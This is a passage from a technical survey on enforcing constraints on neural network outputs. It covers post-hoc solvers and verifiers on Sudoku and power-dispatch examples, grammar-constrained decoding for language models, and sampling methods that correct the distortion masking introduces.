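After the correction, CASPER got 66.0% of boards completely right. CTSketch and A-NeSI, which use the rules in training but do not enforce them on the board, got 25.2% and 18.9%. The logic solver at the end closed most of the gap, and after all the steps had run, the figures were 84.7% for CASPER, 81.0% for CTSketch and 70.0% for A-NeSI. When a fine-tuned language model, Qwen2.5-14B, filled in the board instead, CASPER led CTSketch by 65.3% to 25.4% before the remaining steps and by 81.8% to 80.0% after them.

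## Solving or repairing after the prediction

The Sudoku results with CASPER show that a solver at the end of a pipeline can hide how little the network contributed. How much it hides depends on the solver's job, and people use the term "post-hoc solver" for at least four different jobs.

### Four jobs for a solver

The two generators show the difference, again with the raw prediction (45, 60), which overshoots the 100 MW demand by 5 MW.

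A solver can look for the valid output nearest to the prediction, called the projection. Here the projection is (42.5, 57.5), at 2,150 per hour. The quality of the schedule then depends on the network.

A solver can also look for the valid output that the network scores highest, which requires a network that scores alternatives. Suppose it considers only 40, 50 and 60 MW, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for A and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for B. The most probable values are 50 MW for A and 60 MW for B, which is 10 MW too much. Three combinations add up to 100 MW:

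- (40, 60): 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10
- (50, 50): 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15
- (60, 40): 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06

The solver returns (50, 50), at 2,000 per hour. Large problems have too many combinations to list, so engineers use integer programming, which optimises over whole numbers and can discard many combinations at once, or A* search, which extends the most promising partial outputs first.

Another option is to check each prediction and call a solver only when the check fails. The prediction (45, 60) fails, so a cost-minimising solver replaces it with (60, 40), which costs 1,800 per hour. But if the network had predicted (40, 60), the prediction would have passed the check and the operator would have paid 2,200 per hour.

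Finally, a solver can find the whole schedule itself. If it minimises cost subject to the constraints, it returns (60, 40) whatever schedule the network predicted. The prediction is at most a starting point that shortens the search. The network matters more if it supplies part of the problem, such as a demand forecast. If it forecasts 90 MW when the true demand is 100 MW, the solver returns (60, 30), the cheapest schedule that meets the forecast but not the true demand.

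### Adjusting the weights for one input

An older method repairs outputs without a solver. Lee, Mehta and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-based Inference for Networks with Output Constraints*, continue to train the network on each input until its output is valid:

1. Run the network with a temporary copy of its weights.
2. Measure how badly the output breaks the rules. If it breaks none, return it.
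3. Adjust the copy to lower the network's score for that output. The push is stronger for worse violations, and a penalty keeps the weights close to their trained values.
4. Repeat up to a fixed number of times, then discard the copy.

The method needs only a measure of constraint violation, so it works without correct answers. Because a network reuses its weights across the whole sentence, lowering the score of one invalid output tends to lower the scores of similar ones.

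One task was parsing, in which the network outputs commands that build a sentence's grammatical tree. The commands must use every word and end with a single tree. The best parser broke these rules on 187 of 2,415 test sentences, and the method repaired all but 12. The standard parsing score on those 187 sentences rose from 71.5 to 77.0. In a second task, labelling who did what to whom, the method fixed only 42% of the violations, and A* search fixed 40%. The loop can run out of attempts before the output satisfies the constraints, so the method doesn't guarantee a valid output.

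The rule in the labelling task required each labelled phrase to match a phrase in the parse tree, though the true labels don't always do so. When Lee and colleagues made the rule noisier, A* search did worse than using no rule, while their method still improved accuracy.

### The proposer, the verifier and the solver

Kong and colleagues argue for checking every output and falling back on a solver. Their argument applies when people can write down the hard constraints, when checking an answer is cheap compared with finding one, and when violations are costly. They use Sudoku as a test case because researchers can make the puzzles harder by removing clues while the rules stay the same. Their design works as follows:

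1. A network, the proposer, suggests a complete answer.
2. An ordinary program, the verifier, checks the answer against the rules. If it passes, the system returns it.
3. If it fails, the verifier lists the violations, such as two cells in row 3 that both contain a 5. The system adds the list to the network's input, and the network tries again with the same weights.
4. After a set number of attempts, a complete solver takes over. It finds a solution if one exists and otherwise proves that there is none.

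Every answer satisfies the rules, however bad the network is, because the loop only returns answers that passed the verifier or came from the solver.

The proof assumes that the verifier tests everything that matters, but the example verifier in the paper's appendix never compares the grid with the clues. It checks only that each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9. A network that gave the same completed grid for every puzzle would therefore pass every time, and the solver would never run. Checking the grid against each clue would fix this. Any grid that passed would then be the correct one, because a proper Sudoku has exactly one solution. Most other problems lack this property, as the schedule (40, 60) shows.

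Kong and colleagues also cite results from other fields. In a routing problem with delivery windows, up to ten rounds of refinement cut the share of infeasible routes from 38.22% to 0.03%. In theorem proving, a system that checked each step with a proof checker solved 95.08% of a benchmark. Neither result reaches the 100% they report for Sudoku, presumably because neither field has a complete solver fast enough to settle the remaining cases.

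### When the network misreads a digit

*NeurASP* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023) leaves all of the reasoning to a logic solver. A network takes a picture of a Sudoku board and estimates how likely each of the 81 cells is to be empty or to contain each digit. The solver then finds the most probable reading of the board that has a solution and completes the grid.

The solver also corrects some of the network's mistakes. The table shows how often the system read the whole board correctly.

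| Training boards | Network alone | Ruling out repeated digits | Also requiring a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15% | 49% | 71% |
| 19 | 72% | 90% | 95% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The share of puzzles solved correctly equals the figure in the last column, because the solver makes no mistakes once the puzzle has been read correctly. Kong and colleagues report 100% constraint satisfaction for NeurASP after 25 training boards. But the grids that the solver completes after 15 training boards also all obey the rules, even though 29% of them are wrong.

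A small puzzle shows how a valid grid can be wrong. Each row, column and 2×2 box must contain the digits 1 to 4:

```
1 _ 3 4
3 4 1 2
_ _ 4 3
4 3 2 1
```

The missing digits are 2 in the top row, then 2 and 1 in the third row. What happens after a misreading of the top-left clue depends on the misreading:

- If the network reads the 1 as a 3, the top row has two 3s and the puzzle has no solution.
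- If it reads the 1 as a 2, the solver fills in 1, then 1 and 2. The grid obeys every rule but solves a different puzzle.
- If it reads the cell as empty, both grids are possible, and the solver may return either.

Only the first case reveals the error. Suppose the network gives the top-left cell a probability of 0.5 for 3, 0.4 for 1 and 0.1 for 2. The solver rules out the 3 and correctly chooses the 1. If the probabilities are instead 0.5 for 2 and 0.4 for 1, the solver wrongly chooses the 2, and checking the finished grid against the network's reading finds no error.

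*Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) accounts for such errors in the solver's constraints. Its optimiser can run after any model. It picks the best action whose estimated probability of breaking a rule is below a limit that the user sets. To estimate this probability, the system measures a classifier's errors on labelled data and combines them with a base rate, which the user also supplies.

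Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's draft replies are harmful, and that the classifier passes 5% of the harmful drafts and 99% of the harmless ones. The probability that a draft it passes is harmful is

0.1 × 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.99) = 0.56%

This meets a limit of 1%. If half of the drafts are harmful, the same calculation gives 4.8%, so the optimiser must choose something else. The method assumes that a safe default action always exists. In a reinforcement learning test, it had 3 collisions in 10 million actions, compared with 1,000 to 3,000 for an earlier method at similar performance. However, the guarantee is now probabilistic, and it depends on the base rate and the labelled data being right.

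### How the Sudoku figures have aged

The case against relying on a network alone rests largely on the test that SATNet failed, in which solvers trained on puzzles with 31 to 42 clues are tested on ones with 17 to 34. *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (Miyato, Löwe and colleagues, 2024) compared several solvers on this test, including SATNet, which learns the rules as weights in a softened logic problem. The paper's own network, AKOrN, consists of units that behave like coupled oscillators and settle over many steps. A single long run solved about 52% of the harder puzzles. Running it 4,096 times per puzzle and keeping the run with the lowest "energy", a number that tends to be low when the board is correct, raised this to 89.5%.

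Later work has improved on this in the same test:

| Solver | 31–42 clues | 17–34 clues |
|---|---|---|
| SATNet (2019) | 98.3% | 3.2% |
| Plain transformer (2024) | 98.6% | 5.2% |
| IRED (2024) | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| AKOrN, lowest energy of 4,096 runs (2024) | 100% | 89.5% |
| AKOrN, most confident of 4,096 runs (2026) | not given | 94.4% |
| Neural cellular automaton, most confident of 2,048 runs (2026) | not given | 98.5% |

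The 94.4% comes from *C-voting* (Kubo, Kamiya and colleagues, 2026), which changes only how the system picks among AKOrN's runs. The 98.5% comes from *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues, 2026), whose network is a grid of identical cells that exchange information only with their neighbours. A single run of this network solves 66.1%.

Kong and colleagues say they would consider their thesis refuted if a network broke the rules on fewer than 1% of puzzles in a shifted test chosen in advance, with no solver or checker and no rules built into its design. The cellular automaton comes close at 1.5% but doesn't meet this condition.

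Several networks exceed 99% accuracy when the training and test puzzles come from the same source. On Sudoku-Extreme, a set of puzzles that need much trial and error, *Diffusion as a Training Curriculum for Timestep-Free Iterative Reasoning* (2026) reports 99.90% from a single run. *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026) reaches 99.1% with only about 24,000 parameters, but its network's connections follow a graph of related cells, which builds part of the rules into the design. In *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026), a network trained on puzzles with 17 to 34 clues solved 99.3% of similar ones. Networks can therefore solve puzzles with few clues, and the difficulty in Miyato and colleagues' test comes from the difference between the training and test puzzles.

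Results on other changes are mixed. *Self-Aware Markov Models for Discrete Reasoning* (2026) describes a solver trained on Sudoku-Extreme that failed on only one puzzle in an unfamiliar set, but that set was much easier. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that two well-known learned solvers, HRM and TRM, solved no 4×4 puzzles after training on 9×9 grids. To handle the change, a conventional solver only needs the new size specified.

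### Finding a right answer and recognising it

Kong and colleagues also claim that running a network for longer provides no way to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, which is too strong. Correct and incorrect outputs do differ in energy and confidence on average; otherwise, choosing among runs would not have raised AKOrN's accuracy so much. But neither measure proves that a given output is correct. Kubo and colleagues found that, on mazes, their network could be just as confident in wrong answers as in right ones.

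*Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) separates finding a correct answer from selecting it. The method runs a trained network many times on altered versions of the puzzle. Some versions include a guessed digit as if it were a clue, and others restate the puzzle in an equivalent form. The method solved 99.94% of Sudoku-Extreme when a checker, which takes little compute, selected the answer, and 99.70% when the network's own scores did. On Tapa, a puzzle about shading cells, the figures were 95.9% and 86.7%. The search also stops at different points in the two settings, so selection may not explain the whole gap.

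The evidence on language models comes from 2025 models, so it is weak evidence about current ones. Kong and colleagues cite a score of 33% for GPT-5 on a set of difficult Sudoku variants. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) repeats earlier results in which large reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, solved no Sudoku-Extreme puzzles.

A language model that can run code can write a Sudoku solver and use it. Kong and colleagues accept this as a form of their approach but warn that the model may answer without calling the solver, translate the problem wrongly, or ignore the result. Requiring every answer to pass a verifier deals with the first and third problems. A wrong translation can still go undetected if the verifier uses the same translation, just as a misread digit can.

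### Is the training-set comparison fair?

Kong and colleagues contrast the 25 boards used to train NeurASP with the 216,000 puzzles used to train RRN, a graph network from 2018, but the two networks learned different tasks. NeurASP's network learned to read digits, and people wrote the rules of Sudoku for its solver. RRN learned to solve the puzzles. Its input was text, as Yang and colleagues point out, although Kong and colleagues write that it also had to learn to interpret images. The 25 boards also contain 2,025 labelled cells, each a training example for a digit reader.

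RRN reached 96.6% after training on 216,000 puzzles with 17 to 34 clues. It scored 28.6% on puzzles with fewer clues in a separate comparison by Miyato and colleagues, where the training puzzles had 31 to 42 clues. A further claim, that RRN collapsed on puzzles with fewer clues despite its 216,000 examples, seems to combine these two experiments. The figure of 216,000 is also out of date, since *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* used 1,000 training puzzles plus relabelled copies.

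Kong and colleagues answer that the difference between the tasks is the advantage of using a solver, because the network then only has to read the problem, not reason about it. This is a good reason to write down rules that people already know. Written rules are also easy to change. Yang and colleagues handle a Sudoku variant that forbids equal digits a knight's move apart by adding one rule and keeping the same network. But the ratio doesn't measure how efficiently the two methods learn.

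A network can also learn the rules, so people don't always have to write them. *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* (2025) describes a network that learns constraints from solved grids and represents them as tables of costs. Solving with these tables gave the right answer to all 1,000 test puzzles with 17 clues, the hardest in the dataset. However, this approach can only guarantee that outputs satisfy the learned rules, which may differ from the true ones.

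### What the theorems prove

Kong and colleagues support their position with two theoretical results from other work. One is that predictions on new data in high dimensions almost always involve extrapolation. But this is also true of ordinary test sets, on which AKOrN solved every puzzle, so extrapolation alone does not imply errors.

The other, as they state it, is that for any computable function there are inputs on which a trained model gives wrong outputs with non-negligible probability. This can't be true of every function, because a network whose final weights are all zero computes the constant function 0 without error. There are also finitely many Sudoku puzzles, so a large enough network could in principle store every solution. Theorems of this type usually show that each model fails on some function, which may not be the one a designer cares about.

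They also argue that no architecture can close the gap for discrete constraints without resolving whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem with quickly checkable answers can also be solved quickly. That question concerns problems of unlimited size, so it doesn't rule out a perfect network for 9×9 grids. Still, a high score doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is correct.

### Will larger networks make the check unnecessary?

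Kong and colleagues take most seriously the objection that a large enough network, trained on enough solved examples, might learn to obey constraints reliably without help. The objection draws on fields such as protein folding, where deep learning has overtaken hand-built rules.

Part of their reply, that specialised networks stop improving well short of 99%, is no longer convincing, because the error on their own test fell from 10.5% to 1.5% in about two years. This improvement did not come from scale in the usual sense, since the cellular automaton has 160,000 parameters and AKOrN about 3 million.

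A better argument for checking the network's output is that the check takes little computation. Even a network that is right 99.99% of the time fails once in 10,000 answers, and a check that takes less than a microsecond finds the failure. Improving the network reduces how often the system needs its fallback, but it doesn't make the check slower or less useful. For Sudoku, though, computing time is also a reason not to use a network at all.

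### The average time per query

If the network gets one attempt, the average time is

network time + check time + failure rate × solver time

Kong and colleagues put the network at about 10 milliseconds, the check at under 0.001 and a fast solver at about 0.042 on the hardest puzzles. With a failure rate of 10.5%, the average is about 10.005 milliseconds, so adding the network makes the system more than 200 times slower than the solver alone. Their formula for running time does not show this slowdown because it includes the check and the solver but leaves out the network. Even 10 milliseconds is a low estimate, since AKOrN needed 4,096 runs per puzzle to reach that failure rate.

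A network becomes worthwhile when the solver is slow. The table keeps the network and check times the same and changes the solver.

| Solver alone | Network first, 10.5% failures | Network first, 1% failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.042 ms | 10.005 ms | 10.001 ms |
| 1 s | 0.115 s | 0.020 s |
| 10 s | 1.06 s | 0.11 s |

At a failure rate of 10.5%, the network saves time on average once the solver takes more than about 11 milliseconds. The speed-up can't exceed 1 divided by the failure rate, or about 9.5 here, however fast the network is. The slowest queries get slightly slower, because they go through the network and the check as well as the solver.

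By the same reasoning, letting the network try again saves time on average if its chance of success is above 0.1%, because another attempt takes 10 milliseconds and a success avoids a 10-second solver call.

In an optimisation problem, using the network's answers saves time but can give worse results, because the check accepts any valid answer, whether or not it is the best. Suppose the network's valid schedules cost 5% more on average than the solver's, which are optimal. If the network supplies 89.5% of the schedules, the operator gets answers about nine times faster than with a 10-second solver alone, but pays about 4.5% more for electricity.

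## Constrained decoding: removing invalid tokens during generation

A check or solver that runs after the network can act only on a finished answer. Language models generate their answers one token at a time, so a program can also enforce the rules at each step, before an error occurs.

Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which usually contains tens of thousands of tokens. Software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

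Constrained decoding adds four operations to each step:

1. A program tracks how far the text has progressed through the required format. This position is called the state.
2. It finds every token that could still lead to a valid output.
3. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, which is called masking.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, and draws a token.

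*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) notes that this method works with any model that generates text step by step, as long as the program has access to the model's probabilities. OpenAI's service did not provide them at the time. Commercial providers now run the method themselves and let customers restrict outputs to JSON or a grammar, according to *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025).

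### A record with one field

Suppose a model must report generator A's output as a JSON record containing one whole number, such as `{"a":60}`. The table shows the steps that involve a decision, with invented probabilities.

| Text so far | What may follow | Model's probabilities | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `{` | "The" 0.7, `{` 0.1, other words 0.2 | `{` 1 |
| `{"a":` | a digit | "sixty" 0.5, `6` 0.3, `4` 0.1, other words 0.1 | `6` 0.75, `4` 0.25 |
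| `{"a":6` | a digit or `}` | `0` 0.5, a decimal point 0.3, `}` 0.2 | `0` 0.71, `}` 0.29 |
| `{"a":60` | a digit or `}` | `}` 0.6, "MW" 0.3, `0` 0.1 | `}` 0.86, `0` 0.14 |

Between the first two rows, the format allows only one continuation, so the mask forces the field name and the colon. Without the mask, the model would probably have written a sentence beginning with "The". With it, the most likely record is `{"a":60}`. The mask also allows `{"a":6}`, which has a probability of about 0.21, even though generator A can never run below 40 MW when demand is 100 MW.

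### Tokens that cross boundaries

The example treats each symbol of the format as one token, but real tokens are fragments of text that often begin or end in the middle of a symbol. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the expression `(bvand s t)`. The grammar treats the operator `bvand` as a single symbol, but a model may write `b`, then `v`, then the rest. The parser does not advance until the symbol is complete, so after `bv` the program must also track the letters written so far to determine that only `bvand`, `bvlshr` and `bvor` are still possible.

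A token can also cover the end of one symbol and the start of the next. In the JSON record, `0}` finishes the number and closes the record, while `0]` starts with a permitted digit but ends with the wrong bracket. Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025), in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, report that an earlier tool for code could accept tokens like `0]`. Their method, token healing, removes a token that crosses a boundary between symbols and chooses it again under the rules for both sides.

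The same text can also be split into different tokens, such as `60` or `6` followed by `0`. A tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, so a mask that permits every split can lead the model to generate token sequences that were rare in training. *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (Cognetta and Okazaki, 2024) describes a way to enforce both the pattern and the tokenizer's usual split.

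### Making the mask fast

Testing tens of thousands of tokens at every step would slow generation down, so current tools do most of the testing in advance. Outlines, the tool behind *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (2023), handles regular expressions, which are short formulas for text patterns. It turns the pattern into a finite-state machine, a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them as it reads characters. For a decimal number, one state means "no decimal point yet" and another means "after the point". The token `.5` is allowed in the first state but not in the second, and the token `A` is allowed in neither. Outlines computes the list of allowed tokens for every state once, before generation, and then looks up the list at each step.

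A fixed set of states can't track nested formats, because brackets can open inside brackets without limit. A pushdown automaton adds a stack, which lists the brackets that are still open. The validity of most tokens depends only on the top of the stack, so *XGrammar* (2024) computes it in advance and checks only the remaining few tokens against the whole stack during generation. For example, the top of the stack is enough to check `]` inside a list, but checking `]]` requires looking further down the stack to see whether that list is inside another one.

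For some grammars, the number of automaton states can grow exponentially, which slows both preparation and generation. *XGrammar-2* (2026) therefore combines the stored answers with Earley parsing, a different parsing method. In *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) cut preparation time by a factor of about 18 by considering only the sequences of grammar symbols that real tokens can produce. They also found that other tools often crashed or gave incorrect outputs.

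### The guarantee, if generation finishes

If the code is correct, any output that the model finishes belongs to the formal language, the set of all texts that the rules permit. This holds for any weights, as it does for a constraint layer. But the basic method doesn't guarantee that the model will finish. It could keep adding digits to the number until it reached its length limit, leaving the record without its closing brace.

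*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) builds the length limit into the mask. The method works backwards from the end of the format to compute which states can still reach a valid ending in the number of tokens left. If the text is `{"a":60` and one token remains, the mask allows only `}`. The method works only for constraints that a finite-state machine can express.

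### From regular expressions to type systems

Regular expressions suit formats with a fixed shape, such as dates and product codes. They can also enforce the balance between the two generators, because only 21 schedules in whole megawatts are valid and the expression can list them all. But they cannot ensure that brackets match when they can be nested to any depth.

Context-free grammars can describe structures nested to any depth, because their rules may refer to themselves. A JSON value, for example, may be a list of JSON values. Such grammars describe the syntax of JSON, SQL and common programming languages. They cannot require a program to declare a variable before using it, because that means comparing two names of unlimited length. A program can therefore follow the grammar and still fail to compile.

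Li, Rahili and Zhao go further with sLua, a simplified version of the programming language Lua in which every variable has a declared type. As the model writes, their program keeps a list of the variables that exist at that point and their types. It inserts this list into small grammars, one for each kind of expression. If the code has declared `name` as text and `count` as a number, the grammar for a text value offers `name` but not `count`. When the code could continue in several ways, the program keeps a parser for each and drops any that the next piece of text rules out.

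They used the method to generate new abilities for characters in a video game, where no programmer can fix errors before the code runs. By also restricting the language and which game functions scripts could call, they guaranteed that every script would end without a runtime error, though an ability may still make the game worse.

In a separate 2025 project, Mündler and others applied type rules to TypeScript, a widely used language. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdapTrack*, later tested this type checker on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. It reduced the share of tasks that the model StarCoder2 7B solved on the first attempt from 56.7% to 52.1%. The researchers took the most probable token at each step, so the mask should have left correct programs unchanged. They attribute the drop to limitations of the checker. More complex rules create more chances to exclude a correct program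 by mistake.

### Filling gaps in any order

A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in any order, so the text may have several gaps during generation. A program that tracks only a left-to-right prefix cannot handle these gaps.

Mündler and colleagues instead check after each insertion whether the gaps can still be filled to give a valid text. Take this fragment of C++, where each □ is a gap:

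```
int □() { □ 2; }
```

One valid completion is `int main() { return 2; }`, so generation may continue. In general, a finite-state machine is enough to describe all texts that contain the fixed pieces in this order. To check for a valid completion, the program combines this machine with the C++ grammar and tests whether any text satisfies both. If none does, it rejects the insertion and the model proposes another.

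The amount of computation can grow with the cube of the machine's size. But in the experiments, the search skipped at least 98% of the combined rules, and generation took less than twice as long on average. On C++, JSON and descriptions of molecules, nearly all outputs had valid syntax, and the share that also worked correctly rose by up to 7%. Some runs timed out before finding a valid output. The check also assumes that a gap can hold text of any length, but a diffusion model has a limited number of blanks. In principle, the check could therefore accept a text that no longer fits.

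### How masking changes the model's choices

Masking also changes how often the model produces each valid output. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. After A, the model gives the only valid continuation a probability of just 0.01. After B, the model's continuation is always valid.

The mask allows both A and B because each can lead to a valid output, so the system picks A 90% of the time and then forces the unlikely continuation.

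Now suppose that the model writes 1,000 outputs without a mask and the system discards the invalid ones. About 900 outputs start with A, but only 9 of those are valid. The 100 that start with B are all valid. So 9 of the 109 remaining outputs, or 8.3%, start with A. This method, called rejection sampling, gives exactly the model's distribution *conditioned* on validity, in which the valid outputs keep the same proportions to each other as in the original model. It takes about nine attempts per valid output here, but could take millions under a strict format.

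*AdapTrack* describes a realistic case in which a programmer using version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine learning library, wants the rank of a matrix. The model gives a probability of 57.4% to `matrix_rank`, which no longer exists in that version, 19.2% to the correct replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.2% to `matrix_power`, which does something else. Masking allows the token `matrix` because some valid names start with it, and blocks `rank` only after the model has written `matrix_`. The most likely result is then `matrix_power`, at 57.7%.

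The same effect can override an instruction. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024, *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*) asked the model Mixtral for a string of 0s and 1s ending in 1, and it complied about 90% of the time. They then added a grammar that allowed only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1. With masking, only 30% of the outputs ended in 1, because every output that began with 0 had to become 00000.

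### Feasible mass

The *feasible mass* α is the total probability the model gives at one step to the tokens the constraint allows. In the table for the JSON record, α is 0.1 at the first step, 0.4 at the second and 0.7 at the last two. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) uses α to measure how far masking moves a model from its original distribution.

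Masking divides the probability of each allowed token by α:

q(token) = p(token) / α

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is the average of log(q/p) over tokens drawn from q. Here q/p equals 1/α for every allowed token, so the divergence at one step is log(1/α).

Over a whole output of T tokens, masking divides the model's probability by α₁ · α₂ · … · α_T. Taking logarithms and averaging over masked outputs gives the total:

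KL(masked ‖ original) = E[log(1/α₁) + log(1/α₂) + … + log(1/α_T)]

In the example with A and B, the feasible mass is 1 at the first step, then 0.01 after A and 1 after B. The divergence is 0.9 × ln 100 + 0.1 × ln 1, or about 4.14. Any method that always gives valid outputs has a divergence of at least ln(1/0.109), or about 2.22, because the original model gives valid outputs a total probability of only 0.109. The conditioned distribution reaches this minimum, and masking exceeds it by about 1.93.

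Masking changes the relative probabilities of valid outputs only when the product of the feasible masses differs between them. A low feasible mass at one step therefore doesn't always change these probabilities. In the earlier example, every valid JSON record starts with `{`, so the low mass at that step affects all of them equally. A forced format may still make the model's answers worse because it leaves no room to work out the answer first, but conditioning on validity would not solve that problem.

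Feasible mass can also be used to estimate how often the network would produce valid outputs without the mask. The estimate is found by multiplying the feasible masses across the steps of each masked output, then averaging these products over the outputs. In the example, the average is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109, so 89.1% of the raw outputs would be invalid, even though the violation rate with the mask is zero.

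### Estimating future validity

To get the conditioned distribution exactly, a program would multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, generating without constraints after that token, ends with a valid output. Park and colleagues call this chance *expected future grammaticality*. The product is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for A and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for B, so A's probability is 0.009 / 0.109, or 8.3%. Masking in effect replaces this chance with 1 for every token where it is above zero.

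Computing the chance exactly would mean running the model on every possible continuation, so Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, estimates it from earlier samples. The estimates start at 1 everywhere, which is equivalent to masking. After each sample, the algorithm lowers them according to how much probability the mask removed at each step. If the first sample starts with A, the estimate for A drops to 1% because 99% of the continuations are invalid, and the algorithm picks A only 8.3% of the time from then on.

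The estimates never fall below the true values, and they converge to them with enough samples, but this can take a very long time. In tests with Mistral-7B, the researchers drew 2,000 samples for each problem. On one text-processing task, ASAp produced a correct program 1,588 times, compared with 12 for masking. On another, it converged slowly and produced 69 correct programs, compared with 363 for masking. On some problems, the distribution had barely improved after 2,000 samples.

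Özgü and colleagues estimate the chance with a small statistical model, which they train once per grammar. Their method, SHIM, labels 1,000 unmasked outputs as valid or invalid, then learns to predict validity from the parser's state, the partly written symbol and the next token. On 14 grammars for logical expressions, the simpler version of SHIM took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. On average, its distribution was also four to five times closer to the conditioned distribution than masking's was. The results on database queries were less consistent, and masking was the most accurate on the only query that joined two tables. On the full grammar for such queries, ASAp needed about 84 minutes for a single output.

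SHIM's main limitation is that it gives the same correction to any two texts with the same parser state, even if the model would continue them very differently. SHIM still guarantees valid output because it only adjusts tokens that the mask already allows.

### Weighted samples

Sequential Monte Carlo generates several masked outputs in parallel, called particles, and corrects their proportions with weights. Each particle's weight is the product of its feasible masses. With ten particles, about nine start with A and get a weight of 0.01, while one starts with B and gets a weight of 1. A's share of the total weight is 0.09 / 1.09, or 8.3%. During generation, the method regularly drops particles with low weights and copies those with high weights, to avoid finishing unpromising ones.

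*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) also uses the weights for checks that are too slow to run on every possible token, such as running a partly written program on a test case. Small open models with this method outperformed models more than eight times larger on data science code, database queries, planning goals and molecule design. Both the corrected proportions and the extra checks contributed to the improvement.

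The model must generate every particle, and the method becomes exact only as the number of particles grows. In the example, there is a 35% chance that all ten particles start with A, in which case weighting cannot recover B. Dang and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing better tokens. They train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model of text, to imitate the language model. It is simple enough that they can compute exactly how likely it is to reach a valid ending from each token, and they use this to guide the choice. The guided method came close to the conditioned distribution with far fewer particles.

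*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) proposes another sampling method that repeatedly revises a complete output. Princis et al. (2025) note in *TreeCoder* that this method can converge quickly on structured tasks, while sequential Monte Carlo uses graphics processors better but needs more memory. In a small test by Özgü and colleagues, the revision method took 2.4 to 20 times as long per valid output as SHIM.

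### Going back

A person who typed `matrix_` and then found that `matrix_rank` no longer exists would delete `matrix_` and start again. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) observes that several methods differ mainly in how far they go back after an error. Masking goes back to just before the error, ASAp goes back to the beginning, and the paper's own method usually goes back to somewhere in between.

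*AdapTrack* decides whether to backtrack by comparing a token's probability before and after it finds an invalid continuation. The model first chose `matrix` with probability 60.46%. Ruling out `matrix_rank` lowers that to a corrected probability of 0.55%. *AdapTrack* therefore keeps `matrix` with probability 0.55 / 60.46, or about 0.9%, and otherwise switches to another token, most likely the start of `linalg.matrix_rank`. Overall, `matrix` is then chosen and kept 0.55% of the time, which matches its corrected probability.

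The researchers tested this on 419 functions from another machine learning library, TensorFlow, whose names became longer in version 2. With the model DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, masking produced the correct new name 11.0% of the time and AdapTrack 50.6%. They chose these functions to expose the problem, so the gain was smaller on real code from GitHub, where Qwen2.5 Coder 7B improved from 35.6% to 49.3%. On HumanEval, a general programming test, the same model improved from 64.2% to 69.2%.

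AdapTrack ran the model about 20% more often than masking when the old names were valid, and about 60% more often when they were not. Going back at most eight tokens gave most of the benefit. AdapTrack is proven to preserve the model's relative probabilities only among outputs it has explored, because it treats unexplored branches as entirely valid until it tries them.

### Training under the grammar

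All these repairs leave the model's weights unchanged and, except for SHIM, add substantial computation to every output. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the model to choose well under the mask, so that afterwards it can take the most probable allowed token at each step. The training needs example inputs but no correct answers.

For each input, the model generates four candidates under the mask. Three are random samples, and the fourth comes from beam search, which extends several partial outputs at once and keeps the most probable. A frozen copy of the original model then scores each candidate in two ways:

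- The direct reward is the average log-probability of the candidate's tokens, given the input.
- The reverse reward is the average log-probability of the input's tokens, given the candidate.

The direct reward alone favours bland outputs that would suit almost any input, while the reverse reward favours outputs that preserve enough information to reconstruct the input. Both use the unmasked probabilities, because rescaling after masking gives the only allowed token a probability of 1, even if it was originally unlikely.

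Training compares each candidate's combined reward with the average of the other three. If the rewards are 2, 1, 1 and 0, the first candidate's reward exceeds that average by 2 − 2/3, or about 1.33, so training makes that candidate more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to the original. Training updates only a small set of added weights, called LoRA adapters.

The table gives results for three sizes of Llama model, measured in billions of parameters. The tasks are translating English into glosses (written labels for signs in sign language), classifying scientific abstracts, and finding names in text. The scores run from 0 to 100, with a different measure for each task.

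| Task | Model size | Masking | Masking with beam search | GrammarRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glosses | 1B | 34.2 | 39.0 | 57.0 |
| Glosses | 3B | 62.8 | 66.3 | 68.6 |
| Glosses | 8B | 61.1 | 63.2 | 75.4 |
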